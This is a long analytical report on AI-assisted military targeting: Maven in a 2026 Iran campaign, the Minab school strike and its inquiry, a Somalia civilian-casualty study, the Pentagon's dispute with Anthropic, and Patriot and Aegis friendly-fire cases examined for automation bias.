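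He also said the military had data indicating that the tool saved many aircraft. Iran shot down an F-15E and an A-10, and reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones. Friendly fire brought down three more F-15s over Kuwait. These losses neither confirm nor refute his claim without an estimate of how many aircraft Iran would have shot down under the old process.

### More targets without a victory

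Cooper maintained that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. O'Connor reported that by November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively closed. Both claims about the campaign's success could be partly right, since an air force can destroy thousands of launchers, ships and factories without making a government accept terms.

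Feldstein argues that American leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. He says the software mainly generates as many potential high-value targets as possible and does not assess whether striking them will win the war. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

This criticism applies more to how leaders used Maven than to the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed. American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven, and a slower campaign in 2026 might have achieved no more. O'Connor's reporting supports the claim that AI helped commanders carry out a flawed strategy faster, which is narrower than the headline's claim that AI "betrayed" the war.

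Faster targeting can still make such a strategy more attractive. Suppose a commander can add 300 targets a day with little extra staff work, but a team of specialists still needs three weeks to estimate how Iran's leaders would respond to a blockade. When the president asks for options in the morning, only the strike option will be ready. Commanders may also report the number of targets struck simply because the software counts it. This fits Quinn and colleagues' complaint that the Pentagon has improved its control of individual attacks more than its larger command decisions.

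One remedy would be to record, beside each proposed target, the effect the strike should have and how the staff will check for it. If strikes on 40 missile depots were supposed to halve Iran's launches and the launches continued at the same rate, the staff would have a reason to stop before striking the next 40. Software could compare each day's launches with the forecast, but a commander would have to ask for the comparison.

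### The Somalia study

Supporters of Maven also say it helps protect civilians. An ideal test would compare similar strikes made with and without the software, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. In November 2026 Shabibi, working with Airwars and the news site The Intercept, instead published a comparison of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of the strikes. The deaths per strike are calculated from the counts in Bot Mutiny.

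| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Recorded deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference that size could arise by chance.

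The rules for strikes also changed just before Maven arrived. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, the military had generally needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians, and it could attack suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive allowed attacks on anyone judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules could easily have raised both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each.

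The timing supports that explanation, at least for the first part of the increase. The surge began about eight months before Maven arrived, and the pace hardly changed in Maven's first full year. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation, or about 3.8 a month over nine months, and 47 in 2018, or about 3.9 a month, SpaceWar reported. The pace then jumped, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to that jump by finding more targets, but the dates alone cannot separate its effect from that of commanders' decisions to strike more often.

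Airwars could improve the comparison with records it already has. About nine months of its "before" period fell under the looser rules, so it could compare those months with 2018, when the rules were similar and Maven was in use. Another useful comparison would be a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not yet in use.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that a firm conclusion about AI's role is nearly impossible without the Pentagon's records. The study doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, nor does it support the claim a Palantir spokesperson made to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The results are also weak evidence about the Iran campaign, because the 2017 models did little more than detect objects in video.

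The military could find out more by assessing its own strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures may only make the same errors faster. He also said militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so companies do not supply them.

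### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon depends on private companies for most of Maven. One of them, Anthropic, demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens, Newsmax reported. The Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, accused Anthropic of seeking to control the military and endangering national security, according to *ИИ ошибся в войне с Ираном?*, a summary by the Russian news site Nakanune.ru. Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology, and the company's contract with the Pentagon ended just before the war began.

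Claude nevertheless worked inside Maven during the campaign, which suggests that the Pentagon could not replace it quickly. As of April 2026, Claude still supplied Maven's language functions, but the arrangement was ending, and the Pentagon had named Google, OpenAI and xAI as possible replacements. Google had left the project in 2018 but had since dropped its ban on weapons work.

The Pentagon's position has some force because a commander in the middle of a campaign cannot easily work with software whose maker may decide that an operation breaks its terms, particularly if the government considers the operation lawful. Voters can also hold elected officials, but not a company's managers, accountable for how the military fights. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells and for which purposes, and Anthropic's engineers may know better than a general where Claude is unreliable.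 Cooper's assurance that humans make every final decision implies that Central Command did not need Claude for fully automated strikes in Iran. The disagreement was therefore largely about future uses and who may set limits on them.

Replacing the model would also change the advice. Lamparth and colleagues, and later Payne, found that different language models made different choices in the same simulated crises. An officer who has learned that one model's summaries often omit dates knows to look for missing dates. A new model may include every date but confuse two villages with similar names, and the officer would have to discover that during a war. Before switching, a headquarters could run both models on several hundred past cases and show its staff where the answers differed.

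Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic. The deputy defence secretary wrote in 2026 that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans. The Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to Maven, according to PubKGroup, a digest of government contract news. A new language model can probably use Maven's existing connections, but a new main contractor would have to rebuild them, including more than 150 at European Command. The commands would also have to retrain tens of thousands of users whose daily work depends on Palantir's interface.

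## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of their campaign against Iran, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, a southern city of 80,000 people. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the public evidence about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that people directly involved in the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, haste and too much trust in AI. Three sources had told CNN in July that senior commanders bypassed warnings about the data.

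### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Amnesty International analysed satellite images in which a wall between the school and the base appears between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The building stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* describes images that also showed separate entrances, a football pitch, play areas and markings where pupils lined up. The school had an official website, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Just Security reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency,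 the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labelled the building a legitimate military target.

The school had links with the IRGC. The Associated Press found that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children of families close to the IRGC or other state institutions, though it also took other local children. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Neither the links nor the location made the school a military target. With an accurate record, a planner could have attacked the base but spared the school, or attacked at night, when the school would have been empty.

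### A note in the wrong system

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

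That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data were 10 or 20 years old. Stale records were therefore a familiar problem, and in 2020 GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The 2019 note apparently never reached Maven either.

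The no-strike list was a separate chance to catch the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the office's work on updating it, so the school may have been missing from it.

### A thousand targets in a few days

Diplomatic talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in days, work that would normally have taken much longer, according to The New Indian Express, which also summarised Bloomberg's findings. In earlier conflicts, staff needed several hours just to prepare a proposed target list. Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

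The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with the other candidates, and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Nobody has published how the software ranked it. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was initially "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Israeli officials told the newspaper that nobody had discussed this target with their military beforehand.

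Accounts of the language model's role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude picked out the school.

About three dozen people handled the target before the first missile launch, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders. Each step left a written record. Lawyers considered whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the civilian harm. The responsible commander then had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were adequate. The inquiry found that the answer to both questions was yes, Berliner Zeitung reports, and that people all along the chain were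 very confident the site still belonged to the IRGC.

It is unclear whether Central Command also used the optional vetting by outside analysts. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the vetting took place, the analysts missed the school as well.

### The attack and the death toll

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. Staff heard at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second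 missile hit that area too. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three strikes.

The published death tolls differ by more than 20.

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Accounts differ | Airwars |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils | Airwars |
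| Iranian officials, cited in July | More than 175 | No separate figure | Stewart and Ali |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 | Berliner Zeitung |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | Airwars |

The figures near 157 have the best support. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, using dozens of sources and reconstructing family trees to avoid confusing relatives. The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 after an investigation that included DNA tests. Early counts were difficult because about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first. CNN, citing state media, gives a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from mistaking the early total of 168 for the number of children.

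### Nine months without a published report

The US military reviews important strikes in three stages. The first two were finished within a week and indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third, analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One official told CNN that a separate, independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Another source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

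Lawfare reported that a general from outside the chain of command led the separate inquiry under an army procedure for establishing facts and recommending action. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The command kept the findings and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. CNN's sources also said that Central Command and the Pentagon were restricting planning details that the services had usually shared.

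In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate were both considering measures to force its release. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published it as of 27 November. The Pentagon had taken less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

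The government has changed its public position but has not admitted responsibility. In May, Cooper linked the damage to an American attack. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July, he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times. The mission found no sign of military use at the school and said it was clearly recognisable as civilian. It considered the failure to update and verify the target data more than negligence. The US government rejects that assessment. The mission is an investigative body and cannot convict anyone. A civil case brought by victims'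 families opened in Tehran in November.

### An alert that never came

Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected it to. If the account is right, those staff made an error of omission by leaving a record unchecked when the software raised no alert.

It would be an unusual error of omission, because the software may never have been able to warn of faulty intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The absence of a warning is some evidence that intelligence is sound only if the software can detect problems with it. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true even if Bloomberg's sources are right about the staff, since people can over-rely on software that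 works as designed.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in October, calling Bloomberg's reporting wrong and saying the likely cause was human error, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Officials had told The New York Times much the same about the cause in March, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. But human error can include relying on software for a task it doesn't perform. Maven's training material could help settle the dispute by showing whether anyone had told the staff that the software checked for stale data.

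In CNN's account, according to Common Dreams's summary, commanders approved the strikes despite warnings that the intelligence behind the target list needed fresh vetting. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school. Overriding the warnings was not automation bias, because the commanders were not relying on automated advice. If a computer generated the warnings, the decision looks a little like algorithm aversion, but the sources describe commanders in a hurry and don't suggest that they distrusted the database.

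Both accounts could be true of different people. If the warning appeared in the database but not on Maven's target page, a commander who had received a message about the database would know the data were old, while a planner working in Maven would see an ordinary record. Investigators would need to know which screens showed the warning and who opened them.

They would also need to know how specific the warning was. If 700 of 1,000 targets had the same "out of date" label, it gave commanders no reason to single out the school, though it was a good reason to shrink or delay the whole attack. If only ten had it, staff could have checked them all in a few hours, and ignoring the warning would be much harder to excuse.

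### Many reviewers, one record

If five reviewers each independently catch 80 per cent of errors, together they miss about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵), so about three of every 10,000 wrong records would get through. A commander who sees five signatures on a target may well assume this level of protection.

The multiplication is invalid if all five rely on the same record. A lawyer may ask whether an IRGC base is a lawful target, while a weapons planner asks which missile suits it. Both can answer correctly for the base listed in the database without noticing that the building is a school.

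Suppose each reviewer checks a source outside the record, such as a recent image, only one time in 20, and catches 80 per cent of the errors when they do. Each reviewer then catches 4 per cent of errors overall. The table compares several groups.

| Reviewers in this invented case | Wrong records missed |
|---|---|
| Five independent reviewers, each catching 80% | 0.03% |
| Five who usually trust the record, each catching 4% | 82% |
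| Thirty-six who usually trust the record, each catching 4% | 23% |
| The same five, plus one who always checks fresh sources and catches 80% | 16% |

It would take about 45 of the more trusting reviewers to match the last group of six. Even the figure for 36 is probably generous, because it assumes each reviewer decides independently whether to look. Somebody who receives a target with 20 approvals may feel less need to open an image than the first reviewer did.

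A shared mistake also makes people overconfident. The lawyer's approval may reassure the commander that the site is military, even though the lawyer relied on the database's label. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, likewise kept trusting an early misidentification. To guard against this, a headquarters could have one analyst identify each site from new images before seeing its label.

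### Minutes per target

No public account gives the time that reviewers spent on the school, but a rough calculation shows how much the short preparation could have mattered. It assumes that there were 1,000 targets, that each team assigned one reviewer to each target, and that every target got equal time. It also assumes that reviewers worked 12 hours a day without breaks or other duties, and that the preparation lasted four days, since Bloomberg's sources spoke only of "days".

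| People in the team | Time per target over four days | Time per target over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 29 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 40 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 13 hours 26 minutes |

The first two team sizes match the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team after and before the reported cuts. The Pentagon had built up such teams after civilian deaths in earlier wars, and in 2022 Congress ordered it to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth then cut the teams across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team examined the Minab site before the attack.

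The team did not review the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because the command had left it out of the planning, according to people involved in the inquiry. Its review had become routine, though it was not compulsory. The team would have looked at the surroundings, considered whether civilians might be present and suggested less risky ways to attack. Bloomberg leaves open whether this would have saved the school. Restoring nine posts would not have helped if planners still didn't consult the team.

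Reviewers could also spend more of their time on targets with old imagery. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the school was seven years old. If 100 of the 1,000 targets had imagery more than five years old, one person could have spent 29 minutes on each in the same four days. That is probably enough time to look at a recent satellite picture and a public map. A database search by date would find those 100 targets, if the database recorded the dates of the imagery.

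Sankar has said that tasks which once took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. If the task were reviewing 1,000 targets, the average time per target would fall from four hours to about 14 seconds. However, he was speaking about tasks in general. A headquarters that saves this much time can also choose to spend a few hundred hours of it on checking.

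### Weighing the causes

The outdated record is the best-supported explanation for the strike. AP, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times all reported that an analyst had identified the change years earlier, but that the information did not reach the people who needed it. Without the error, planners would have had no reason to choose the school. This mistake can happen without AI, as the case of the decades-old data in Syria shows.

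Haste made the error harder to catch, but more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at the site again. The military had already had about seven years to act on the analyst's note. The missing civilian-harm review would also have helped only if it had led someone to recheck the site, though the review team would at least have asked who was in the building.

CNN's account is the most serious for the commanders, because it means they knew about the danger and accepted it. It rests on three anonymous sources. The claim that staff over-relied on Maven also rests on anonymous officials, and Palantir disputes it. That claim may also explain less, because staff who had never trusted Maven to find stale records would still have had a few days to check more than 1,000 targets. They might, however, have told their commanders that there wasn't enough time.

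Maven may also have contributed even if it worked correctly and nobody misplaced their trust in it. It cut hours of list-building to minutes, which probably made it easier to prepare an opening attack of this size at short notice. Checking each target against fresh evidence did not speed up nearly as much. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A command short of experienced targeting staff has a strong reason to use software that speeds up list-building, but it also has fewer people who can spot a bad entry.

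### The checks added to Maven

After the attack, Palantir built new tools for Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence" and identify factors that would disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg. The tools also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Sankar said the company had built additional AI agents to double-check more of the work "outside the process that we own". Palantir maintains that it was never responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, so the military needs to decide who is responsible when the new tools fail to catch a deficiency.

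Neither the source nor Sankar explained exactly how the tools work. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. For Minab, a useful tool might have reported that the latest image was seven years old, that a public website placed a school at the site, and that an analyst had described a change in 2019. It could have found the analyst's note only if somebody had connected it to the system that stored the note. An agent that only reread the target database would rely on the same record as the other reviewers.

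The new tools could also encourage the mistake that Bloomberg's sources described. Staff now have reason to expect Maven to flag stale intelligence, so they may check even less when it raises no alert. A short statement with every target would reduce that risk by listing which sources the tool searched, the date of the newest image, and what the tool could not reach. For example, "No conflict found; no image since 2019" should prompt staff to check for newer intelligence, which a blank space would not do.

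To find out whether the tools work, an evaluator could assemble several hundred sites whose present use is known for certain, including some that had changed from military to civilian use but kept their old labels in the target records. Minab should not count for much in this test, because the developers presumably had it in mind when they built the tools. The number of changed sites also matters, because a tool that found all ten errors in a small test could still miss up to about a quarter of errors in general, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it found all 100 in a larger test, that upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

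The evaluator should also measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the tool flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. It would flag about 107 targets, only eight of them wrong. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take about 36 staff hours, which four people could manage in a day. But officers who have just cleared 15 right targets in a row may start to clear the next one without looking, and CNN's account suggests that commanders in a hurry may override even a correct warning. The evaluator should therefore give real staff the flagged targets under a deadline and count how many wrong ones they still approve.

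Results from actual operations would be even more convincing. Outsiders lack the records to collect them, as Shabibi's comparison of strikes in Somalia showed. The military could collect them internally by recording every flag, what the officers did about it, and what later analysis found at the site. That would require a full intelligence review after a strike, and nobody had ordered one for Minab more than four months after the attack.

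## Patriot and Aegis: two services, two ways of trusting automation

An air-defence crew may have only a minute to check a target, while the staff who put the Minab school on a target list had days. The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and launches interceptors at them, and the US Navy's Aegis does much the same from warships. The technology is similar, but the two services have taught their crews to treat it differently. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting false computer classifications. In 1988, the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner after misreporting data that their ship had recorded correctly.

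### Consent and objection

Patriot and Aegis both follow rules that people wrote in advance. Each system records the position, speed and altitude of every object on its radar as a numbered track, which an operator or the computer labels as friendly, unknown or hostile. One important clue comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal queries an aircraft and its transponder replies with a code. The correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken.

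Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings that crews can choose.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track |
| Identify automatically | Automatic identification mode | Separate rules that query tracks, label them or remove clutter | Chooses which settings to switch on |
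| Recommend an attack | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" | Must order the launch |
| Attack automatically | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" | Can stop the launch |

If an operator freezes when the system recommends an attack, nothing happens. If the operator freezes in an automatic mode, the missile goes.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, says the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its approach after using that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and it also cut crews' training and experience. By 2002,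 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to each engagement and let them identify tracks by hand even when the automation was on. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a "bias towards the system" and the Navy's a "bias towards the human".

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

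The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry wanted tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

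The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered either kind of query.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited.

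They also had little information from outside the battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry found that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the airspace. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and fired from 25 kilometres away.

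The joint command had divided responsibility for the airspace. A land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the American army's air-defence units, while an air commander in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but the procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the reach of their missiles.

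Central Command's investigators found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are compatible with this because they mostly concern faults in the rules, training and equipment.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders another chance to check each target.

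On 2 April, Patriot radars reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, this was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

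According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigation instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary said that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests a deliberate shot, but did not explain the misidentification.

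Hawley's account explains more of the sequence of events, and he led the Army's later work on crew vigilance. But he had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he also had a reason to favor this explanation. If he is right, the standby procedure failed because the officer giving the order did not know, or forgot, that "ready" meant "fire". Reports of the same missile from two batteries may also have looked like strong confirmation, although the same interference could have affected both radars.

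### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did damage. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them were mistakes. A crew could watch thousands of aircraft pass without a mistake and conclude that the computer was almost never wrong. When a threat appears on the screen, however, the error rate among engagements matters more.

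The board identified weak connections between air-defence systems as a major shortfall. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft lacked adequate communication links and could not reliably tell which of their tracks showed the same aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an army briefing obtained after the war said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air.

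These problems made each other worse. Crews cut off from the joint air picture had little information besides the computer's label, and those who had learned to trust the label had little reason to delay firing while they looked for other evidence. Misidentification also put Patriot batteries at risk. An Air Force F-16 fired on one during the war, though the US Army reported no deaths or injuries.

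After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, according to Hawley. The Army later added more oversight of launches and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

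### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. A jammed gun forced the cruiser into a turn so sharp that books and equipment fell off the desks. About seven minutes after detecting the airliner, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing the roughly 290 people on board.

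The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's computer tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also a military Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14s used |
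| Altitude in the last minute | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Falling, to 6,000–8,000 feet in several recollections |
| Speed in the last minute | About 370–385 knots | Increasing, to 445–450 knots in two recollections |
| Type of aircraft | Not determined | F-14 |

The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had used a separate control panel to query the area around the airfield, and the panel did not follow the airliner automatically as it flew away. He announced an F-14, and another sailor typed that label onto a large screen in front of the captain. An officer asked someone to check the civilian flight schedule. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the failed check partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

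The belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, but the operators' consoles could, and would have shown the airliner climbing. General George Crist, who led Central Command, said the petty officer who kept calling out a falling altitude could not have been reading it from his display. A medical team suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what he perceived.

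The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at his console. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Investigators could not recover what the captain or the adviser had done at their consoles, so nobody can establish what they looked up.

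The ships' shared data may also explain some of the wrong figures. When the Vincennes and the frigate Sides both tracked the airliner, their data link replaced the Vincennes's number for it, 4474, with the number from the Sides, 4131. A British destroyer then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed that two of the crew remembered for the airliner. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. The tapes show one operator doing so for five seconds, which suggests but doesn't prove that this mix-up caused the false reports.

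### Was it algorithm aversion?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. In their 2024 comparison, Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but they more cautiously suggest that the crew failed to recognise the information.

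The inquiry supports only part of this. Aegis measured the altitude correctly and recorded a civilian type of IFF reply (Mode III), but it didn't conclude that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew had no such conclusion to reject. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The Mode III reply couldn't settle the question, because military aircraft could send one too. Under standing orders, an operator had labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" in the system. The regional joint command's directives required ships to label every track from Iran that way, and Crist ordered a correction to them.

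Some of the Aegis crew ignored or misread the correct altitude they had. This had the same effect as rejecting good data, but algorithm aversion implies that people prefer their own judgement to the machine's. The air-warfare adviser never compared the two, because he trusted his shipmates and didn't look at the altitude himself.

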